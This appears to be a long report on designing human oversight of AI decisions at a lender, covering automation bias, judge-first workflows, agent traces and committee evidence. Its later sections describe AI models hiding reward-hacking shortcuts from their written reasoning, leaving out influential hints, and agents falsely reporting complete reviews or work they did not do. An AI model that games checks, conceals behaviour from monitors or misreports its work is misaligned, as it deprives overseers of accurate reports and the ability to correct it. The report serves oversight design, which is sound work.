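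A recorded first judgment is useful to a committee even if final decisions don't improve, because it shows what the recommendation changed. Without one, if an officer approves a loan that the system also recommended, nobody can normally tell whether the officer agreed or just went along with it. Partly for this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) showed workers the advice after they had made a first choice. This order made it possible to measure precisely how often workers adopted the advice, and it also made clear to them that someone was keeping track.

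All this depends on hiding the output until the officer has decided. In the study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their worklist which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those scans in the software with AI support, then switched to other software for the rest. Asking the lender's officers to record their own judgement before seeing the output would achieve little if the list of waiting applications already showed the AI's rating as a red or green dot beside each name.

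### Steps that make people think first

Having operators judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required second diagnosis serves the same purpose. Software can also make people wait for a recommendation, request it, or answer a question about it.

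*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which people either could request the AI's recommendation or had to wait for it. These participants relied on wrong advice less often than people who got a recommendation and explanation straight away, but their decisions were no better overall, possibly because they also ignored more good advice.

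Another weakness of on-request advice is that people decide when to ask for it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. That may be sensible caution, but at the lender it could mean that officers consult the system least on the largest loans, whether or not its advice on them is good.

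The wording of a forcing question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

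People who examined assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often and those who considered "what if" questions accepted them most often, a statistically significant difference. However, neither group differed reliably from people who had no forcing questions, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing one question over another than for adding a question. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a lender that chose a design by asking its officers could have picked the worse one.

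Some forcing designs don't work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, whom such designs are supposed to help. *Who Does What?* adds that forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors' alert fatigue. An officer who has to answer "Have you checked this recommendation?" 125 times a month will soon click "yes" without reading it, so a specific question such as "Which document supports the income figure?" is better because it is harder to answer without looking.

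### Evidence instead of a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. Most explainable AI recommends an answer and then justifies it, which leaves the person to react to the recommendation. An evaluative system instead presents the most plausible options, with evidence for and against each. The person chooses which options to explore and makes the decision. For a loan application, the screen might list a steady income and no late payments as evidence for approval and a high debt ratio as evidence against it, without recommending a decision.

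According to the research behind Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, people making decisions quickly narrow the options to a few and then look for reasons for and against each. A recommendation cuts this process short. Miller intended evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and expected it to take more effort.

Kornowicz tested the central element with 375 people in Germany. Each read 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, about four real people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The AI was right in 75% of cases at a 50% cut-off. Its evidence consisted of feature attributions, written in words and sorted into those for and against a high income. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to click one button to see the evidence for and another to see the evidence against.

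The study scored the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. An 80% estimate that someone earns above the median scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
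| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in the Brier score could be due to chance (p = 0.154), so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made decisions worse. But it didn't make them better either, and people took longer with it than with a recommendation alone.

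Withholding the recommendation also did not make participants think harder about the people they were judging. Of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group, 57 opened both sides of the evidence every time, usually within a few seconds of each other. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 of the personal facts on average, compared with 3.1 in the group without AI.

An experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz also describes, had the opposite result. Participants sorted houses into low, medium and high prices using six features, and evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions without slowing them down. Unlike in Kornowicz's test, the evidence was on screen from the start, there was less of it, and participants compared three options instead of two. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. Also, the evidence in Kornowicz's test came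 entirely from the 20 facts already on screen, so it gave participants nothing new to check.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same whether participants had a recommendation, only evidence, or no AI. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was there than people without AI did, while those who saw only evidence needed about the same amount. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle did not prevent this effect of recommendations.

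Whether a lower standard is harmful depends on the decision. People in this experiment started out very cautious, and the recommendations made them only a little less so. A lender whose officers refuse too many good applicants might welcome that change, but a committee would want to know about it and could not detect it from an accuracy figure. The evidence-only group also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those with a plain recommendation.

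Miller and co-authors still describe evaluative AI as a research programme. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building it on formal models of argument and calls this a long-term agenda. The lender would be rash to rebuild its whole screen around the idea now.

A smaller change is to keep the output but stop phrasing it as an instruction. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which people read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that participants followed a biased system's advice when it told them what to do, but kept to their own unbiased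 judgment when the same system only flagged a risk of violence. "Income could not be confirmed" may therefore be safer on a loan officer's screen than "Refuse".

### Choosing cases for closer review

The lender can't examine all 1,000 applications closely, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. One option is to look again at any application on which two independent judgments disagree. Breast screening programmes already do this by having two radiologists read each scan and settling disagreements through a further review called arbitration.

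*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent readings by radiologists and found as many cancers, but arbitration rose by 38%. The extra arbitration reduces the time saved by having fewer readings.

The paper's own study used AI as the first reader, followed by a human. Final accuracy was lower than with two humans (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Yet when the first opinion was wrong, the second readers had roughly twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Telling reviewers which opinion is the machine's may therefore help them correct false alarms but occasionally lead them to reject a correct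 finding.

Disagreement can't reveal mistakes that the officer and the system both make. If both overlook the same missing debt, the case looks settled. The lender should therefore also review a random sample of cases where they agree, as well as types of application that the system is known to handle badly, such as those from people with seasonal income. It could also withhold the system's recommendation for those types. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists several reasons real systems may withhold advice, including the model's uncertainty and the difficulty of the task.

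### Acting on a doubt

An officer who suspects a mistake needs something to do about it. EU law requires providers to make several kinds of intervention possible, and the draft European standard on oversight treats some of them as separate functions. They differ in what they ask of the software:

| Function | What happens at the lender | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The officer decides without using the output | A way to hide the output and record that the decision does not rest on it |
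| Override | The officer replaces the recommendation with another decision | Both decisions equally easy to select, and a short list of reasons |
| Reverse | The officer undoes a decision that has already taken effect | A way to reopen the case, hold a payment and correct the letter, with both decisions kept on file |
| Safe stop | An authorised person halts recommendations for all applications or for one type | A clear choice of scope, a queue for manual decisions, and a list of unfinished cases |
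| Escalate | The officer passes the case to someone with more knowledge or authority | A named recipient, a deadline, and the officer's question attached to the file |

To stop the system safely, the lender needs enough staff to process applications without it, as well as a stop button. Suppose an application takes 25 minutes without the system and 10 with it. Stopping the system for a month would add 250 hours of work, or about 31 hours for each of the eight officers. Stopping it only for 100 sole traders would add 25 hours, or about three each. A team leader is much more likely to order a stop that adds three hours per officer than one that adds 31, so the lender should make partial stops possible before it needs one.

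Escalation depends on people being willing to admit that they don't know. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", AI advice made people less willing to say it, even when the advice was wrong. Even when paid for right answers, they were less willing than people without AI. An "unsure" option would therefore help more on the screen where officers record their own view than on the one that shows the recommendation.

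Organisations can discourage intervention without forbidding it. Catalonia's prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Officials can confirm its estimate on their own, but if they change it, a second person must validate the change. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, even though fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra step may not be the main reason, since officials also don't see that reoffending rate when they use the system.

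The lender's daily target could have the same effect. If an officer has six applications a day and ten minutes for each, an override that takes five minutes longer than an acceptance uses half the time set aside for another application. If escalated cases don't count towards the target, the officer loses the whole ten minutes. The lender can correct these problems by counting escalated cases and making an override take about as many clicks as an acceptance.

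Penalties for overriding can be harder to spot. If a manager investigates each default that follows an override but treats a default on a recommended loan as bad luck, the safest choice for an officer is to accept the recommendation. The manager should review both kinds of default in the same way. The experiments with monetary stakes provide some evidence that paying people for being right makes them more willing to override AI advice, and more accurate as a result.

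### Oversight as a job

Checking a system's work is also a separate task, and often a dull one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. Groups of three psychologists or computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 marked answers, then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

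Most participants started by re-marking every answer. This was unworkable with less than 15 seconds per answer, as they said afterwards. One participant knew the task was oversight but "reverted to old habits" because the page looked like an exam to be graded. Others felt useless, bored or stressed.

The researchers organised what they learned around SMART, an existing model of good work with five characteristics. They derived twelve points for designers to consider:

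- Stimulating work uses varied skills and has a purpose that people can see. Participants wanted a separate area for borderline tests, where a correction could save a student from failing.
- Mastery means understanding the AI, understanding one's own role and getting feedback. Some groups added figures showing how their corrections had changed the overall results.
- Autonomous work leaves people some choice about when and how they do it, for instance by letting them sort the tests and save some for later.
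- Relational work connects people with colleagues and with those their decisions affect. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors. Some also wanted to chat with the AI as a colleague, which the researchers warn could bias their judgment.
- Tolerable work has a manageable load and no conflict between roles, so that overseers don't feel responsible for redoing everything the AI did.

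To avoid slipping back into grading, two groups removed the "accept" and "reject" decision for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the whole task. That would make the overseer's job easier, but a committee might not be able to tell which tests anyone had looked at. The lender can't use this design because its officers have to decide every case. Its software could, however, log which files a team leader opens when auditing finished cases, without requiring a verdict on each.

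### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The workshops lasted a few hours, but oversight goes on for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with exercises for a statistics course. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

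By the first workshop, tutors were calling the task tiring, boring and tedious. They had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they doubted the task was worth the effort. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They wanted to help students and did not feel that reading chat logs did so.

In week nine the researchers introduced six changes:

- A conversation filter let tutors choose chats by criteria such as length.
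- Peer sharing let them post a chat with a comment for the other tutors.
- A feedback inbox gave them comments on the feedback they had written.
- A save-for-later function set a chat aside.
- Student messaging let them write to the student concerned, who could not reply.
- The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, using themes from the tutors' feedback. It now gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

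Tutors liked the filter and peer sharing best. Seven of the eight valued choosing which chats to review, which made the work more stimulating, though they still found it repetitive. Peer sharing gave them what one called "a sense of community". They had already been sharing anonymised chats privately before the function was added. Even so, seven tutors rated the task as sociable as before or less so. The researchers suspect that peer sharing had made tutors notice how little contact the task offered.

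In the questionnaires, every tutor's sense of mastery rose except one's, which stayed the same. But in the final workshop the tutors still could not tell whether their feedback made a difference, mainly because the team had applied it to the assistant only once in three months. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. At least one tutor noticed the change in the assistant, but nobody could trace a better answer to a comment or see whether any student had learned more.

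The tutors also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant should do. One realised they had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this. It can display a standard and show people where they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide what the standard is.

The study is small, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. They got all six changes at once, and nobody measured whether they found more of the assistant's mistakes. A filter could make oversight worse if people use it to choose the most entertaining cases. At the lender, officers shouldn't choose their own applications, but a team leader could use a filter to find cases such as accepted applications from people with irregular income.

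The lender can avoid the tutors' main frustration with little effort. Its committee could decide what counts as an error, such as whether the system should leave out irregular overtime, and tell officers each quarter what it did with their reports. An officer who has flagged the same income error nine times without a response has little reason to keep reporting it.

### Training and time per case

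Experience gives people some protection from wrong advice, but the amount varies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, false alarms had no effect on very experienced readers, but the study had only nine readers in total.

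Evidence on training is more limited. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people in every group got better at telling real themes from false ones after ten practice rounds with feedback. But those who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their standard of evidence over those rounds. Practice with an AI can therefore improve people's skill at the task while also making them rely more on the AI.

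The choice of practice cases therefore matters. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that readers would find the system credible. An ordinary training course could create the same impression by accident. If the lender's officers practised on six past applications in an hour-long session and one recommendation in ten was wrong, more than half of the sessions would contain no wrong recommendations. The trainer should include two or three on purpose and go through them afterwards.

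Officers also need time to use what they have learned. AI often makes people faster. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from six seconds to three without a significant change in accuracy. But designs that ask people to look at evidence or decide for themselves often take longer, though Le and colleagues found no delay. These designs added 10 to 20 seconds per decision compared with a plain recommendation in experiments by Kornowicz and by Benk and Miller. In Everett and colleagues' trial, they added one to one and a half minutes per case compared with having the AI from the start. If managers use the time AI saves to set higher targets, officers will skip those steps.

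### Two workflows for the lender

In the first workflow, officers spend ten minutes on each application and see the recommendation when they open it. In the second, they record their own decision before they see the recommendation. They can't change that first entry, and if it conflicts with the recommendation, a second officer spends five minutes settling the case. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which an auditor or committee examines disagreements, because people who judge first can still be swayed by wrong advice afterwards.

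The best available estimate of the extra time comes from Everett and colleagues' trial. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who judged first took 723 seconds per case and those who had the AI from the start took 631, so judging first took about 15% longer. The same increase would turn the lender's ten minutes into roughly eleven and a half. The other figures are assumptions: officers initially disagree with the system on 150 applications, and in either workflow they spend two minutes writing a reason for each of 105 overrides.

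| Minutes per month | Recommendation first | Judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 1,000 applications | 10,000 | 11,460 |
| Reasons for overrides | 210 | 210 |
| Second officer on disagreements | 0 | 750 |
| Total | 10,210 | 12,420 |
| Per application | 10.2 | 12.4 |

Judging first would take officers another 2,210 minutes a month, or about four and a half hours each. If they caught half of the 40 wrong recommendations they now let through, each additional catch would take about 110 minutes. If they caught only five, each would take more than seven hours. The lender can't tell from the trials so far which to expect.

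It could start with 200 applications a month, 150 of the kinds on which the system makes most mistakes and 50 chosen at random. At the same rates, this would take each officer about 55 minutes a month, or somewhat more if disagreements are more common in the difficult cases. The random 50 would also give the committee a regular measure of how often officers and the system disagree before either has influenced the other, which override totals can't provide.

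## Making the work of AI agents reviewable

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Suppose the lender asks an agent to work out a sole trader's average monthly income from twelve bank statements. The agent finds all of them except the March statement. It leaves out transfers between the applicant's own accounts, adds up the other deposits and reports €3,000 a month.

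With a risk score, a case officer has a few inputs and one calculation to question. With the agent's income figure, the officer has to review choices that the figure doesn't show. The agent treated March as an average month, but if the applicant earned nothing in March, the average falls to €2,750. The agent also counted a tax refund of €3,300 as income. Removing only the refund gives €2,700.

More steps also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent takes 60 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, about 55% of its runs will be free of errors (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but the officer can't tell from the result which ones are left.

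Most agents display a trace, a record of the steps they took and the reasons they gave. A trace detailed enough to reveal an error is often too long to read, while a summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

### What people missed in the full trace

In the Microsoft Research study *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better trace over three rounds, each with twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its screen shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

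In the first round, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

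Most of the aquarium errors came from small decisions the agent made. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held two.

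Participants also disagreed about what a correct result was. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three people who noticed wanted different figures: the average, the highest or the weekend price. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Several changed their request after seeing a result. The lender can settle some of these questions in advance, for example by deciding whether tax refunds count as income, but others will come up only when an agent processes an unusual file.

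### A flowchart, citations and a specification

In the second round, participants judged whether the results of finished tasks were correct. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the first round. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, linked each to marked-up screenshots, and kept the full trace available beside it:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
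- The citation design gave a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made.

| Design | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
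| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Its lead over the flowchart on wrong results is only six judgements, and each design had its own set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier.

Participants' comments are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent went to a sensible website and compared prices without showing that it read the wrong price. But participants found the specification hard to follow without knowing the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often when using it than when using the other designs. They liked seeing the assumptions, and one praised the specification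 for showing what the agent could not find, which the other two designs left out.

On average, participants ranked the original trace last by preference. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking put it first because of its detail.

### Faster checks, but more confidence in missed errors

For the third round, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the original trace and four with the new interface, and had about five minutes per result. Half of the results were wrong.

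| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is a standardised difference with a small correction for sample size. The 41-second gap in the time taken to catch an error is about two thirds of a standard deviation, and the minus sign means that people were faster with the new interface.

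The confidence intervals are very wide. The new interface might save much more time than it did on average in the study, or might even add a little time. Its effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't establish that accuracy stays the same. The interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero, and the researchers calculated so many intervals that one could exclude zero by chance.

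The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the original trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that the new interface did not help participants in this small sample catch more errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from correct results, which participants rejected twice with the original trace and never with the new interface.

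The increase in misplaced confidence could matter a good deal at work, since an officer with doubts may ask a colleague, while a confident one probably won't. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers based them on the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly described a requirement as met, the screen showed a tick. The lender could reserve ticks for requirements that separate software has checked against a source document, and label the rest "reported by the agent".

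The study's setting also limits what the lender can conclude from it. The participants had all used agents before, and the researchers tested only one agent. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. A working product would have to generate the requirements and highlights automatically, and these would contain mistakes that the handmade ones did not.

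### Showing reasoning to people who know something the AI doesn't

Many AI products also display a language model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how seeing this text affects people who have information the model lacks.

In their online experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had more influence on the correct answer than either of the others. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. For every candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw the recommendation without any reasoning, another saw it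 with brief reasoning and a third saw it with long reasoning.

| Second set of candidates | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy over the first set (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups became more accurate once they had the extra rating, but accuracy rose less among those who saw reasoning. The researchers conclude that the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and use their own knowledge too little. Shortening it didn't solve the problem.

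The effect is modest, as a four-percentage-point difference in agreement is less than one decision in 20 for each person. Reasoning had also made people slightly more accurate on the first set, so the smaller gain partly reflects a higher starting point. The participants weren't experienced recruiters working on real applications, and a formula determined the right answers. But the effect remained even though participants judged first and knew exactly what the AI lacked.

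A case officer may know from a phone call that an applicant has just lost their biggest customer. An agent that has only the bank statements can write a long and sensible analysis of the applicant's income that misses this fact. The lender could ask officers to note anything they know that isn't in the file before they see the agent's reasoning, and ask afterwards whether the recommendation takes it into account. The experiment did not test this, so the lender would need to.

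### Whether written reasoning is a true account

Like other explanations, a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful to what the model did. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint causes the model to change its answer to B, a faithful account should mention the hint.

Models often don't mention the hints that influence their answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found much higher overall rates, but they depended on the scoring method. A language model judged the reasoning faithful in 69.7% of cases, while a combination of keyword rules and another model gave a figure of 82.6%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage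 points on hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. If a supplier tells the lender's committee that its model's reasoning is "83% faithful", the committee should ask which hints were tested and how faithfulness was judged.

The same paper found that models sometimes mentioned a hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answer to the user. The paper measured this by counting keywords, so how often it happens is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that an operator who keeps only the final answer may lose useful information.

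Training can make written reasoning less informative. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

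In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer writing about shortcuts, even if it still takes them.

These percentages are shares of shortcuts, not of tasks. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by looking for shortcut-related words would have seen a big improvement while the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The run was not part of any model Google released, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as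 an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning can still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring it can reveal a model's intention to misbehave, but that it misses some cases and should be used alongside other safety methods. The paper also warns that developers' choices could weaken this monitoring. One such choice may be recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use it.

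### Reports of work that agents did not do

A busy officer is more likely to read an agent's final report than its reasoning. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports describe the agent's work correctly. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and compared each report with a record of which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

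In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of these runs, the agent falsely reported a complete review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

The agent falsely claimed a complete review 409 times but opened every file in only 366 runs. Even if it claimed completeness in all 366, such claims were more often false than true in this test. The developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

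Reports from everyday work also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. The final reports referred to about one in eleven of the agents' actions. Any readable summary has to omit most steps, but these reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not a person later had to correct it, so readers can't use the level of detail as a warning sign. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

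Agents sometimes give users false reports of their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent misrepresenting its own actions. Because the figure covers only accounts of failures, it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work in general. In one case, a user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

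### What an operator can tell a committee

An agent's text is reliable evidence of what the agent wrote. To tell an oversight committee what the agent did, or why, an operator usually needs something else. For the income calculation, the difference looks like this:

| Statement to the committee | Is the agent's text enough? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent reported that it had read every statement." | Yes | None needed |
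| "The agent read every statement." | No | A system log of the files it opened |
| "The agent's reasoning mentioned a missing statement, and I followed this up." | Only for the first half | The officer's own note and the document they found |
| "The agent ignored the applicant's nationality, because its reasoning never mentions it." | No | Repeated runs in which only the nationality changes |
| "The income figure is correct." | No | A check against the statements and the lender's rules |

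If an agent writes in its reasoning that it guessed a figure, the officer should investigate, even though the remark could be wrong. The absence of such a remark deserves less weight, because the agent may have guessed without mentioning it.

### Designing a report that people can check

The report should start with the result and the assumptions that could change the decision. Suppose the sole trader needs an income of €2,600 a month to qualify. The agent's figure of €3,000 is high enough, and so are the figures from changing one assumption at a time (€2,750 and €2,700). But if the sole trader earned nothing in March and the refund doesn't count, the average is €2,475, which is too low. The officer needs to see this combined figure, because checking each assumption separately would suggest that neither matters.

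An agent may also make assumptions that it doesn't list. In the Microsoft study, some participants worried that a short list meant something was missing. The lender could have the agent answer a fixed set of questions for every file, so that officers can see when it has left one unanswered. The questions could include whether any document was missing and whether any large deposit was a one-off.

Each claim should link to evidence for that exact claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to find faults in code and reported "All clean." The line of output it relied on showed only that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The program could still have found errors. The paper recommends that reports state what a check established and list unfinished checks separately. At the lender, "Income verified"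 would become "Added up deposits from 11 statements; March missing; source of the €3,300 deposit not confirmed", with a link to each document.

If the lender wants a second AI system to check such claims, it should test that system first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether agents' claims matched their actions, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from that measure.

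Officers should have to approve only consequential actions. Magentic-UI requests approval before an action that can't be undone. In the coding sessions, about 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. Requiring approval for every action would have produced about 61 requests per session, compared with about one every five sessions for those commands alone. The lender's list should also include actions with serious effects outside the system, such as sending a letter to an applicant, releasing money or changing a customer's record.

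An approval request should show what will happen and the evidence for it. Some participants in the Microsoft study also wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. However, approval cannot replace checking the result. The agent in the income example only reads documents and does arithmetic, so it could get the figure wrong without triggering a request.

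Finally, the software that runs the agent should log every file opened, command run and result returned, and the agent should not be able to edit this log. The screen should show the log separately from the agent's account so that officers can tell them apart. Ordinary software can then compare the two and warn the officer if, for example, the agent reports reading twelve statements but opened only eleven. The log can't show whether the agent understood what it read. It would list the statement with the tax refund as opened, but the officer would still have to notice that the refund isn't income.

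## Preparing evidence an oversight committee can question

A system log can help a case officer check one income figure. The lender's committee needs evidence about all 3,000 recommendations in a quarter.

### What a committee decides

The committee can approve the system, restrict it, demand changes or stop it. A restriction might exclude a group of applicants from the system, or require the software to hold every refusal letter until an officer signs it.

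The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, released a draft menu of non-binding practices for comment in June. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes advice on matching a bank's response to the evidence about a system. If results are poor, the bank may need to update, redevelop or retire the system, while mild concerns may only require more tests and closer monitoring. The bank can also adjust the outputs, add human checks or confine the system to lower-risk work, often as a stopgap until it has fixed the cause.

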